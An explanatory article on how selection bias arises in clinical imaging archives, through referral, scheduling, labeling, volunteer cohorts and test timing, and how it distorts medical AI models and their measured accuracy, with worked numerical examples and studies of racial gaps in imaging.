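# Selection bias in clinical imaging data and in the medical AI trained on it

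## What is selection bias, and how does a scan reach a training set?

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the patients in a dataset and the patients about whom someone wants to draw conclusions, caused by how patients entered the dataset. Clinical imaging data are especially prone to it because hospitals take X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to answer a question about one patient, and researchers collect the images later. Many medical AI models learn from such collections. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels on thousands of images, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The developers intend the model for some target population, perhaps every patient in an emergency department or every smoker over 55, but the archive contains only people whom a doctor decided to scan.

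### From a cough to a labelled image

If a 67-year-old man has coughed for ten weeks and a nearby hospital later releases its chest X-rays for AI research, whether his lungs appear in the release depends first on whether he thinks the cough is worth mentioning. *What are the demographic predictors and barriers to self-care engagement* (El-Osta, Altalib and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,255 UK adults online, and 14.0% reported a cough in the previous two weeks. For everyday symptoms, most respondents took over-the-counter medicine or waited, and about 2% saw a general practitioner (GP). The survey also has selection bias because its respondents were volunteers, with too many graduates and too few people over 65, so its percentages do not represent the UK population.

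A Finnish survey is closer to the man's case. In *Healthcare-Seeking Behaviour Due to Cough in Finnish Elderly*, Kaulamo, Lätti and Koskela (2023) questioned 1,109 members of a pensioners' organisation who were 64 or older and had a cough at the time. Of those who had been coughing for less than three weeks, 9.3% had seen a doctor about it, compared with 39.9% of those who had been coughing for more than eight weeks. Half of the people who had coughed for more than ten years had never seen a doctor about it. People who had not seen a doctor about their cough in the past year tended to have no asthma, a drier cough and better self-rated health. In that year, 7.1% of the sample made 55.9% of the visits. Hospital records of cough will therefore over-represent people who have phlegm or asthma, or who visit often. However, only 23.6% of the organisation's members answered the emailed survey, and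 they did so during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Publicity can change who goes to see a doctor. *Evaluation of a national lung cancer symptom awareness campaign in Wales* reports that GP visits for cough among people aged 50 and over were 24.3% higher during the 2016 campaign than in the same period of 2015. An X-ray archive from that summer would probably include people who would have waited in 2015. Medical knowledge about coughs is similarly skewed. *Chronic persistent cough in the community* pointed out in 2007 that most reports on the causes of chronic cough came from specialist clinics, and so described patients whom another doctor had already referred.

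If the man does see his GP, the GP must then decide whether to request a scan, and GPs differ widely in how readily they do so. *Associations between general practice characteristics and chest X-ray rate* (Bradley, Barclay and colleagues, 2021) found that the median English practice requested 34 chest X-rays a year per 1,000 patients, while the middle half of practices ranged from 26 to 43. The recorded characteristics of practices and their patients explained only 18% of the variation. *General practice chest X-ray rate is associated with earlier lung cancer diagnosis* (Bradley, Neal and colleagues, 2025) found that patients with lung cancer at the practices that X-rayed most had 13% lower odds of a late-stage diagnosis than those at the practices that X-rayed least. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the practices may account for part of it. Still, a hospital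 can expect to collect more advanced tumours if its local GPs are reluctant to request X-rays.

Before a patient is scanned, a doctor has to order the test, the clinic has to schedule it and the patient has to attend. Wang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Variation in Cardiovascular Care Cascades*, measured these steps for heart tests in 16,475 emergency department patients who had a blood test for heart damage and whose electrocardiogram indicated raised risk. Within six months, 13.6% had an order for a heart test, 12.1% had an appointment and 11.6% had completed the test. Not all of these patients needed a test, but nearly all who went without one had no order. At similar measured risk, patients on the US public insurance for people who are disabled or both old and poor had about half the odds of getting an order compared with commercially insured patients.

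Missed appointments are more common elsewhere. Radiology Business' *Patients miss nearly 24% of outpatient imaging appointments* reports that patients at the University of California, Irvine, completed 76% of nearly 81,000 booked scans. Most of the rest were cancelled, and patients who were younger, single, poorly insured or from disadvantaged neighbourhoods missed more. UCI Health's *Addressing risk factors could limit number of missed imaging appointments* (2024) also lists transport and work schedules as obstacles. The Irvine figures count bookings, so if someone cancels on Monday and comes on Thursday, the first booking still counts as missed. The emergency study counted patients over six months, which may be one reason its losses after booking look so much smaller.

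A patient's condition affects which machine is used and whether the image is kept. Someone too ill to stand has a chest X-ray in bed from a portable unit, some pacemakers rule out an MRI, and a patient who cannot hold their breath produces a blurred image that a later quality check may discard. Developers often take their labels from the radiologist's written report, which may not exist. In 2017 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, disclosed that one hospital in Portsmouth had 23,000 chest X-rays from the preceding year without a formal review. Doctors interviewed for *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* (2026) often received X-rays with no report, and South African doctors in *Doctors' perspectives on the quality of medical imaging in public hospitals* (2024) described reading the films themselves. A dataset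 that takes its labels from reports leaves out patients whose images have no report.

The image is now in a hospital archive, but most archives never become datasets. Those that do tend to belong to large university hospitals, whose patients are not typical of sick people in general. In an Austrian survey of 3,500 people, reported in *Unregulated access to health-care services is associated with overutilization*, 64.6% had some health complaint within a month, 46.0% received care, and 0.31% were inpatients at an academic medical centre. University hospitals also scan outpatients, so 0.31% understates their reach. *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026) finds a similar problem in the datasets themselves and attributes it to convenience sampling and the concentration of data in a few institutions. The bias can also favour healthier patients. In obstetrics, according to *Artificial intelligence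 for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* (2026), healthier women attend more routine visits and so supply more data, while specialist centres collect the severe cases.

Researchers then apply filters, and they commonly require complete records. Sicker patients tend to have more records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found about five times as many days with laboratory results among severely ill surgical patients as among healthy ones. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* warns that choosing patients for completeness over-selects the less healthy.

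The last step is labeling. If the label has to come from a biopsy, only patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy can be labeled, a problem researchers call selective labels. If the man in our example had a clear-looking X-ray, he would have no tissue diagnosis and would not be in a dataset of biopsy-proven cases and controls.

### Selection as a variable

Statisticians compress this whole chain into one variable, S, which equals 1 for a person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Write X for the image, or for whatever else the model receives as input, and Y for the diagnosis. A model trained on the dataset estimates P(Y | X, S=1), the probability of the diagnosis given the image among people who got into the dataset. Its users need P(Y | X), the same probability in the target population. Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two, and it is simplest in odds:

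odds(Y=1 | X, S=1) = odds(Y=1 | X) × P(S=1 | X, Y=1) / P(S=1 | X, Y=0)

The fraction on the right is how many times likelier a person with the disease is to enter the dataset than a person without it whose image is identical. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray means cancer in 10% of all people who have such a shadow, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that those with cancer were three times as likely as those without it to be in the archive, because they had also lost weight or coughed up blood. The odds in the archive are then 3 to 9, and the model will estimate a 25% risk of cancer from the shadow. That estimate is right for the archive's patients but two and a half times the actual risk among all people with such a shadow.

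The fraction equals one and the two probabilities agree when S depends only on X or, more generally, when S carries no further information about Y once X is known. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the GP makes the referral before anyone has seen the image, based on symptoms, age, smoking and worry. If the model receives only pixels, anything the GP knew that the pixels do not show can push the fraction away from one.

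Selection can also bias a model's predictions when patients are not chosen by their disease. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) consider a third group of variables, U, which cause selection. In their illustration, a model trained on data from one hospital predicts heart disease from age, sex and diabetes, and the target population is that of the United States. Income, education and disability affect who comes to the hospital. If disabled people have more heart disease than others of the same age, sex and diabetes status, and the hospital sees disproportionately many of them, the model's risk for a 60-year-old diabetic man will differ from the national risk, because the two average over different mixtures of disabled and non-disabled men.

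### Two unrelated conditions that look linked

Besides shifting a probability, selection can create an association where none existed. This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician who described it in hospital data in 1946. It arises when two separate causes can each bring a person into the dataset.

Suppose 5% of people have a disease D and 10% have C, another cause of cough. The two are independent, so having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Doctors refer everyone who has D, C or both, and nobody else. The share with neither is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so doctors refer the other 14.5%, and 5 / 14.5 = 34.5% of those referred have D. The table shows the counts for 1,000 people.

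| | All 1,000 people | The 145 referred |
|---|---|---|
| Share with D | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 145 (34.5%) |
| Share with D among those who have C | 5 of 100 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Share with D among those without C | 45 of 900 (5%) | 45 of 45 (100%) |

C and D are unrelated in the whole population. Among the referred, a patient without C must have D, because only C or D leads to referral. If C is visible on an X-ray, a model trained on the 145 images will predict D whenever C is absent. In a screening programme that invites everyone, it would flag all 900 people without C, 855 of whom do not have D.

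Real doctors don't refer patients by so strict a rule, but a looser rule weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose doctors also X-ray 5% of the people who have neither condition, perhaps before an operation. That adds about 43 people to the referred group. Among referred people without C, the share with D then falls from 100% to about 51%, which is still ten times the true figure.

### Does selection act on the image or on the diagnosis?

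How much of the bias an analyst can correct depends on what influenced the selection. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) analyze this using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that forcing a change in A would change how likely B is.

They begin with the direction of causation between image and label, and propose testing it by asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image beforehand. A clinician who outlines a prostate tumour on an MRI scan to plan radiotherapy would draw a different outline on an altered scan, so the image causes the label. A mole's biopsy result would stay the same if somebody edited the photograph, and in this case the disease causes the appearance. The direction is less clear for labels that come from radiology reports, because the radiologist may have known the patient's blood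 results when writing.

The diagram then includes the selection variable S, with arrows pointing into it from whatever influenced inclusion. Sometimes the only arrow comes from the image X, as when a quality check discards noisy scans, or when a doctor examines a mole through a magnifying instrument and orders a biopsy only if it looks suspicious. In these cases, selection leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But the biopsy dataset contains few ordinary moles, so a model too simple to fit every kind of mole will fit the suspicious ones best. If the dataset has no moles of a certain appearance, a model has no examples of them to learn from.

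If the only arrow into selection comes from the diagnosis, selection instead preserves P(X | Y), the way diseased and healthy patients look. Castro and colleagues include hospital admission, the recruitment rules of clinical trials, and developers' common practice of balancing a training set between cases and controls in this category. This kind of selection changes the prevalence, the share of the group that has the disease. For example, an image ten times as common among diseased people as among healthy ones implies a risk of 81% where 30% have the disease, but 24% where 3% have it. An analyst who knows the true prevalence can correct for this, for instance by reweighting the training examples.

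Hospital admission fits that description poorly, though. Hospitals admit people with severe pneumonia more readily than people with mild pneumonia, so the pneumonia in their archives looks different from pneumonia in people who stay home, and P(X | Y) changes along with the prevalence. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, manifestation shift, for a change in how a disease appears in the body, and they hold that no one can correct it without strong assumptions about the change. Much of referral's effect on imaging data is probably manifestation shift.

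The hardest case has arrows into S from both the image and the diagnosis, or from causes of each. Causal analysts call S a collider in this case, and looking only at people with S=1 creates a false association between its causes. Berkson's table is one example, and Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as another. Correcting for this generally requires data on enough other variables to remove the false association, and some knowledge of how the selection worked.

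They distinguish this from dataset shift, where the training data and the later patients differ for some outside reason, not because of selection from a common population. Their example is a prostate model trained on younger men scanned in a high-resolution research scanner and then used on older men scanned in ordinary clinical machines. Age and scanner change together, so the model may mistake image quality for a sign of cancer risk.

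### How selection distorts measured accuracy

Selection affects the test set as well as the training set, so it also affects the published accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Both depend on the score the developer chooses as the cutoff for a positive result. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single cutoff. It is the chance that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates of disease. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 20% risk, about twenty of them should turn out to have the disease.

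A change in prevalence alone makes a model poorly calibrated, as the move from 81% to 24% showed, but doesn't change the other three measures. Berkson's paradox can distort the AUROC too. In the example with 1,000 people, a crude model that looks only at C, and gives a high score to anyone without it, reaches an AUROC of 0.95 among the 145 referred but 0.5 among all 1,000. A developer who drew both the training and the test images from the referred would see no sign of this drop.

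A spectrum effect is a change in measured accuracy caused by a change in the mix of mild, severe and healthy patients. Suppose an X-ray model finds 90% of large tumours and 40% of small ones. In a hospital where four tumours in five are large, its sensitivity is 80%. With the same threshold, its sensitivity is 50% in a screening programme where one tumour in five is large. The mix also affects specificity. Pneumonia is easier to tell from a clear chest than from heart failure, so having many clear chests in a test set raises the measured specificity.

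Verification bias arises when the result of a first test influences which patients get the definitive test. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. The scan flags 60 of the people with cancer and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors then biopsy all 150 people with a positive scan but only one in ten of the 850 with a negative scan, and those 85 biopsies find 4 people with cancer and 81 without. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity appears to be 60 out of 64, or 94%, and its specificity 81 out of 171, or 47%. The 36 people with cancer who were not biopsied appear in the records as healthy or not at all.

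## Who gets referred for a scan?

Doctors request scans for some groups of patients more often than for others. Most of the evidence comes from US emergency departments. The largest study, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Diagnostic Imaging* (Marin, Rodean and colleagues, 2021), covered 13,087,522 emergency visits to 44 US children's hospitals between 2016 and 2019. White children had an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI scan during 33.5% of their visits, compared with 24.1% for Black children and 26.1% for Hispanic children.

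The visits differed, though. In 34.0% of white children's visits, the child lived more than 20 miles from the hospital, compared with 9.3% for Black children. Hospitals also admitted white children more often (14.3% against 9.4%). More of the white children may have had a serious condition or been referred by another doctor. Marin and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to compare visits that were alike in age, sex, insurance, distance, type of diagnosis, hospital and several other respects. The adjusted odds ratio, which is the odds of a scan in one group divided by the odds in another with those factors held constant, was 0.82 for Black children and 0.87 for Hispanic children, both compared with white children. If 33.5% of white children's visits include a scan, a ratio of 0.82 means that about 29% of Black children's visits do.

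Matching the adjusted rate for white children would have added imaging to 59,993 visits by Black children. Matching the raw rate of 33.5% would have added imaging to about 314,000. Roughly four fifths of the raw gap is therefore associated with factors that the database records about the visits. Doctors are not necessarily responsible for the rest, because the database has no measure of how ill a child was on arrival. Marin and colleagues tried to address this by looking only at children who went home the same day, and the ratio for Black children fell slightly, to 0.79. A remaining weakness is that the model adjusts for admission and final diagnosis, both of which a scan can change, for example by showing appendicitis.

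The racial gap in imaging also depends on how much choice the doctor has. After major trauma to several parts of the body, about 95% of both Black and white children had imaging. For digestive complaints, the adjusted figures were 37.7% for Black children and 42.5% for white children. Ultrasound had the widest gap of any type of scan, with a ratio of 0.69. A collection of trauma CTs from these hospitals would be less skewed by race than a collection of abdominal ultrasounds.

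A follow-up on 12.3 million visits to 38 hospitals in the same database found that, at every hospital, Black children were less likely than white children to have a scan. The gap remained after adjustment for each hospital's average imaging rate, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because Black children go to hospitals that scan less. It also tended to be wider at hospitals with more minority patients, although the correlation was modest (−0.37). Developers who add such a hospital to a dataset to make it more diverse will include more Black children, but their sample of Black children may be no less biased.

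### Adults in emergency departments

Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, used administrative records of 3,683,055 adult hospital encounters in four US states from 2016 to 2018. Each patient left with a main diagnosis of nausea or vomiting, abdominal pain, chest pain or fainting. Coding rules allow a symptom as the main diagnosis only if doctors found nothing more specific, so any CT scan, stress test or endoscopy these patients had presumably found nothing. Among people who went home from the emergency department, Black patients' odds of having a related test were 0.74 times those of white patients, after adjustment for insurance, neighbourhood income and hospital. Hispanic patients had the same odds as white patients.

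The ratio for Black patients was 0.92 among those whom the hospital kept for observation and 1.00 among those it formally admitted. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that time pressure in the emergency department makes snap judgements more likely. An archive of inpatient scans may therefore be more balanced than an emergency archive, but only for people who became inpatients. Black patients were less likely to stay in hospital (17.6% against 20.9%).

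No guideline settles which older people with abdominal pain need a scan. Unachukwu, Adjei-Poku and colleagues (2025), in *Images in Black and White*, examined 1,656 visits by such patients from a national survey of emergency records covering 2013 to 2020, and found that 67.0% of the white patients had a CT or ultrasound, compared with 52.8% of the Black patients. These figures are unadjusted, and only 234 of the visits were by Black patients. The Black patients were also somewhat younger, which could account for part of the difference. There is little sign that their complaints were milder, since staff classed 13.5% of them as emergencies, compared with 6.5% of the white patients, though triage levels did not differ significantly between the groups.

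The same survey covers head CT. Yee's *CT use in the emergency department has increased more than 2-fold* reports on a study that Layne Dylla of Yale and colleagues published in *Neurology* in November 2025. The odds of a head CT were lower for Black patients (odds ratio 0.9), for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes (0.82), and at rural hospitals (0.76). Emergency visits with a head CT rose from 7.8 million in 2007 (6.7% of visits) to 15.9 million in 2022 (10.3%). A head CT archive from 2022 probably contains many people whom doctors would not have scanned in 2007.

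Racial gaps in testing can close over time. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* found that Black and Hispanic girls with a fever were tested less often than white girls in the early 2000s, but at similar rates by the end of the study period. A gap measured in one decade, or for one test, may not be present in a dataset from another decade or for another test.

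### Evidence from outside the United States

European evidence is thinner, partly because US hospitals have long recorded patients' race and European ones mostly have not. Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025), in *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, acknowledge that much of their material is American. One of their European examples comes from Spain, where women with a single lung nodule were more likely than men to have follow-up, while men were more likely to go on to an intervention. A dataset with biopsy labels would under-represent such women, even if the hospital had scanned as many of them as men.

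Hospitals also differ in how readily they scan patients. At a large hospital in Seoul, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Advanced Radiology Utilization in a Tertiary Care Emergency Department*, counted 105.5 CT scans per 1,000 emergency visits in 2001 and 289.2 in 2010. At a Chinese hospital, according to *Trends in Computed Tomography Utilization and Association with Hospital Outcomes*, the share of emergency visits with a CT rose from 9.8% to nearly 14% over four years, and abdominal CT roughly quadrupled. In a dataset pooled from both hospitals, the Seoul patients would probably be less ill on average, because their hospital scanned patients more readily.

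### Too many scans or too few?

A gap in scanning rates could mean that doctors scan white patients who don't need it, or that they fail to scan Black patients who do. Marin and colleagues think that much of the imaging of white children is unnecessary, and point to earlier findings that white children had more head CTs even when their risk of a serious injury was very low. Parents' requests may play a part. Ellenbogen and colleagues suspect both errors. White patients in their study had more tests that found nothing, but they also cite research in which emergency departments missed appendicitis and heart attacks more often in Black patients.

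Good evidence suggests that CT is overused in general. *A Quality Improvement Campaign Reduces Head and Cervical Spine Imaging* reports that the number of US emergency visits with a CT rose from 2.7 million in 1995 to 16.2 million in 2007, without a matching rise in life-threatening conditions. According to *Concurrent emergency head and cervical spine CT utilization*, 2–8% of neck CTs find a fracture. That low share doesn't prove overuse, because missing a broken neck can leave someone paralysed, so scanning fifty people to find one may well be justified.

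The share of tests that find disease, called the yield, can't by itself show whether doctors use the same risk threshold for two groups. If scans of Black patients find disease more often than scans of white patients, doctors may be waiting until Black patients look sicker, but the groups may also differ in their mix of risks. Yield is an average over everyone scanned, whereas overuse and underuse depend on the lowest risk at which a doctor will still order a scan. Suppose a doctor scans everyone in two groups who has a risk of at least 12%. If 50 of the 100 patients scanned in the first group have a risk of 12% and 50 have a risk of 40%, the yield is 26%. If 90 of the 100 scanned in the second group have a risk of 12% and 10 have a risk of 40%, the yield is about 15%.

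Yield also leaves out people who were not scanned, and underuse can only be found among them. Unachukwu and colleagues conclude that telling the two readings apart requires a study that scans everyone or follows patients after they go home.

The same hospital, and even the same doctor, can make both errors. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. In its model, a doctor orders a scan when the patient's risk exceeds that doctor's personal threshold. Thresholds varied widely, but doctors also failed to target the patients at highest risk, which cut the yield by a third. Such a doctor could scan fewer people and still find more clots. Something similar happens when doctors read images. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* describes a study in which radiologists who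 diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it, and differences in skill explained nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

### Mullainathan and Obermeyer on heart attacks

The most thorough attempt to find both errors at once is *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer. They studied emergency patients and the tests doctors use to look for a blocked heart artery: stress tests, which observe the heart under exertion, and catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart and takes X-ray images of its arteries. They counted a test as having found something if the patient then received a stent or a bypass operation. They trained a machine-learning model on the records of tested patients to predict that outcome, then compared its predictions with what doctors did for other patients.

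Doctors tested many people the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely led to treatment. Doctors also left many high-risk people untested, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die. An earlier version of the study, which used a large national sample, classed more than half the expensive tests as wasted. Being paid per test could explain why doctors test too much, but not why the same doctors also test too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the pattern to errors of judgement. Doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

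Doctors see the patient and the model doesn't, so they may have had good reason not to test some patients the model rated high-risk. Those patients may have looked well, or been too frail for surgery. The bad outcomes among untested patients are evidence against the first explanation, but not the second. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared emergency department shifts, some of which test more than others. Patients don't choose their shift according to how much it tests, so if doctors had been right not to test the high-risk patients, arriving on a high-testing shift would not have helped them. In fact, more testing helped high-risk patients and did not help low-risk ones. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of yields, because chance partly determined who was tested.

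Their use of stents as a yardstick is less secure, because a stent reflects a cardiologist's decision, and trials have cast doubt on how much stents help people with stable heart disease. The model was also trained only on tested patients, so its scores for untested patients are extrapolations, which the researchers had to check against later events. More generally, Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out the conditions under which data on past decisions can reveal systematic mistakes by doctors, judges or managers, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes. Without those conditions, a decision that looks odd may reflect something missing from the data.

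### Selection before the doctor decides

Some people are missing from the archives because no doctor ever considered whether to refer them for a scan. Insurance matters here, as it did for the heart tests in the first section. In Marin and colleagues' data, public insurance covered 79.5% of visits by Black children but only 44.2% of visits by white children. The gap in imaging between Black and white children was almost the same within each type of insurance, though, so insurance cannot fully explain it. Poor physical access is another barrier, since some clinics have equipment that cannot be adjusted for patients who use wheelchairs. Parkar and colleagues cite a 2010 US survey in which 61% of women with disabilities aged 50 to 74 had had a mammogram in the past two years, compared with 75% of other women.

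Distance probably deters patients with mild illness more than those with severe illness. Few parents drive 40 miles to a children's hospital for an earache, so the distant patients in its archive are likely to be sicker than the local ones or to have rarer diseases. Children from distant towns who have earaches are in another hospital's records or in none.

Screening trials and research cohorts scan people without symptoms, so participants don't need a doctor's referral, but they do have to volunteer. The National Lung Screening Trial, which enrolled 53,454 current and former heavy smokers in the United States, is a well-known source of chest CTs for AI research. Its participants were younger and better educated than eligible people in a national survey, and less likely to be current smokers, according to a 2011 report from the trial. All three traits are associated with a lower risk of lung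 cancer, so the trial's images probably contain fewer tumours than the same number of scans from the whole eligible population would.

People who volunteered for UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about 500,000 people, were healthier than the general population. The study invited some 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that, among people aged 70 to 74, the death rate was 46.2% lower for male participants and 55.5% lower for female participants than in the general population. Cancer rates were also lower, by 11.8% for men and 18.1% for women. Participants who later came for brain, heart and body scans had in effect volunteered twice, and Lyall and colleagues reported in 2022 that they were healthier than the other participants.

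Fry and colleagues argue that the cohort is still useful for studying causes. To find out whether smoking causes a disease, researchers need enough smokers and non-smokers, but these people need not be typical of the country. This argument is reasonable for many questions about causes, but it doesn't extend to prevalence. A model that learns what a "normal" 70-year-old brain looks like from these scans will learn what it looks like in unusually healthy people.

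### What a dataset inherits

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 700 have a 1% risk of some disease, 200 have a 5% risk and 100 have a 30% risk, so 47 people in each group have the disease. Doctors scan people in group A if their risk is 5% or more, but people in group B only if it is 30%, and the scans find every case.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the archive | 300 | 100 |
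| Of those, people with the disease | 40 (13%) | 30 (30%) |
| People with the disease who are not in the archive | 7 | 17 |

Group B has fewer patients in the archive and appears more than twice as likely to have the disease, although the two groups are identical. Group A's scanned patients include 200 with only a 5% risk, who lower its average. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn that group B is at higher risk. If a later researcher links the scans to the full patient records and treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, the error reverses, and group B appears to have less disease, with 30 cases against 40. Researchers call this kind of unequal missing information disparate censorship.

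The table is the same whether doctors overuse scans in group A or underuse them in group B. Which is true depends on where the threshold should be. The answer matters for patients, and it also determines which extra data model builders need. If group A's threshold is right, they need images of people in group B who never had a scan. If group B's is right, a good hospital wouldn't have scanned the 200 low-risk patients from group A, and a model meant for that hospital will rarely be used on anyone like them.

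A barrier unrelated to how ill people are, such as a bus route that stops running, makes a group smaller in the archive without making it look sicker or healthier. Barriers of cost and distance are rarely so neutral. People put up with more trouble when they feel worse, so the patients who get past these barriers tend to be sicker than those who stay at home. Volunteer cohorts such as UK Biobank are skewed the other way, because the people missing from them are disproportionately the ill and the poor.

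The mistakes that Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe could distort how the disease appears in imaging archives. If doctors test people with chest pain too readily and overlook people whose heart attacks begin in other ways, the archives will contain scans of many patients with chest pain and healthy arteries, but few with blocked arteries and no chest pain. Those few will mostly be people whom a doctor had some other reason to test.

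## How does the timing of a scan change what the data say?

Doctors decide whether and when to test a patient, and their level of worry affects both decisions. The time of a test is therefore a clue to the patient's condition even before anyone sees the result. The best evidence for this comes from blood tests, because hospitals run so many of them and record the time of each.

### The hour of the order

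Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in a single year, 2005–06. They measured how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, having had the test was a significant predictor, whatever the result. It usually predicted death, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests, it predicted survival, because doctors at these hospitals typically order them at routine check-ups.

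Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived if the count was low and 91.4% if it was high. Doctors rarely see anyone at 4 am who isn't seriously ill, so a normal result at that hour predicts lower survival than an abnormal one in the afternoon. Repeat tests show the same pattern. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but 97.4% among patients with a low count at least a year after theirs.

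Agniel and colleagues then compared two kinds of model for each test. Both used the patient's age, sex and race. One added the test result, and the other added the test's timing (the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of that type). Adding the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and for 118 of those (68%) the timing was the better predictor.

Each of these comparisons used only one test, so they don't show that timing matters more than biology in general. When a model can combine dozens of measurements, their values predict better than their timing. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted which intensive-care patients would die in the next 12 hours. A model given only how often staff had taken each measurement, and how many hours had no reading, reached an AUROC of 0.76. A model given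 the measured values reached 0.85, and one given both reached 0.86. The counts also differed by race. In the first 24 hours, after adjustment for severity of illness, staff recorded blood oxygen 30.6 times for white patients and 28.8 times for Black patients.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. Their model predicted complications in patients with blood or ovarian cancer with a mean AUROC of 0.734, against 0.649 for a model that used only the number and time span of the tests. Timing adds more when a model has little other information. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, the AUROC of a hospital warning score based on age and five vital signs rose from 0.831 to 0.849 when it also included whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests.

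An X-ray taken in the middle of the night is more likely to come from a portable machine and to show tubes and wires. Even without a timestamp, an imaging model can probably use these signs as a partial clue to how worried the doctor was.

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that if a doctor's decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, an analyst can't use one dataset to separate the effect of that decision from the patients' biology. Suppose that doctors measure lactate, a blood marker of shock, in 200 of 1,000 patients, and that 40 of the 800 untested patients die. The hospital's records would be the same whether 10 or 150 of the untested patients had high lactate. If 10 did, at least 30 of the deaths happened at normal lactate, and lactate is a weak guide to who dies. If 150 did, all 40 deaths may have been among them,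 which would make lactate a strong guide.

Shahin and colleagues show that comparing several hospitals can provide evidence against the claim that a model has learned biology common to all of them, but cannot establish that claim. In their worked example, outcomes for patients the model does not distinguish differ by 9.6 percentage points between two sites, although the disease behaves identically at both. Tests that a hospital performs on every patient can help, because no one has to decide whom to test. Imaging archives are more limited than laboratory records because they lack even a row for the untested patient.

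### One patient, many images

Rusanov and colleagues found that testing of surgical patients increased steadily with the severity of their illness. On the anaesthetist's rating, which runs from 1 (healthy) to 4 (an illness that constantly threatens life), patients had laboratory results on 1.47 times as many days in class 2 as in class 1, 3.38 times in class 3 and 5.05 times in class 4, with age, diagnosis and procedure held constant. For medication orders, the class 4 ratio was 6.85. The unadjusted averages for laboratory results were closer together, at 9.4 days a year for class 4 and 2.9 for class 1. One likely reason is childbirth, since women in labour are mostly healthy but have many blood tests.

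A few patients can supply most of the images in an archive. If 900 patients have one scan each and 100 have ten, the archive holds 1,900 images, and 1,000 of them (53%) come from 10% of the patients. Suppose that half of the frequently scanned patients have some disease, compared with 5% of the others, and that the disease is visible on every scan. Then 95 of the 1,000 patients have it (9.5%), but 545 of the 1,900 images show it (29%). A model trained on all the images will learn the 29% rate.

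Repeated images of the same patient are common in two widely used chest X-ray collections. NIH-CXR14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain, has 160,861 images of 67,625 patients, an average of 2.4 each. Developers have to put all of a patient's images in either the training data or the test data, since otherwise a model can score well by recognising the patient.

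Repeated records can also make a test set look larger than it is. Lübberstedt and colleagues divided each patient's laboratory history into stretches of 10 to 30 days and normally allowed at most ten per patient, so that heavily monitored patients would not dominate. For myelodysplastic syndromes, a rare group of bone marrow disorders, they raised the limit to 20 to get enough cases. The AUROC was 0.71 with the higher limit and 0.62 with the lower one. The 21 positive stretches in the test set came from four patients, one of whom supplied nine, which is too few people for either figure to be reliable.

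Keeping one image per patient is the obvious remedy, but it requires a rule for choosing the image. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used one X-ray per patient and gave priority to X-rays that showed the disease. This suited its experiments, which needed enough positive images, but it would be a poor way to estimate risk, because a patient with nine clear X-rays and one abnormal one would count as abnormal.

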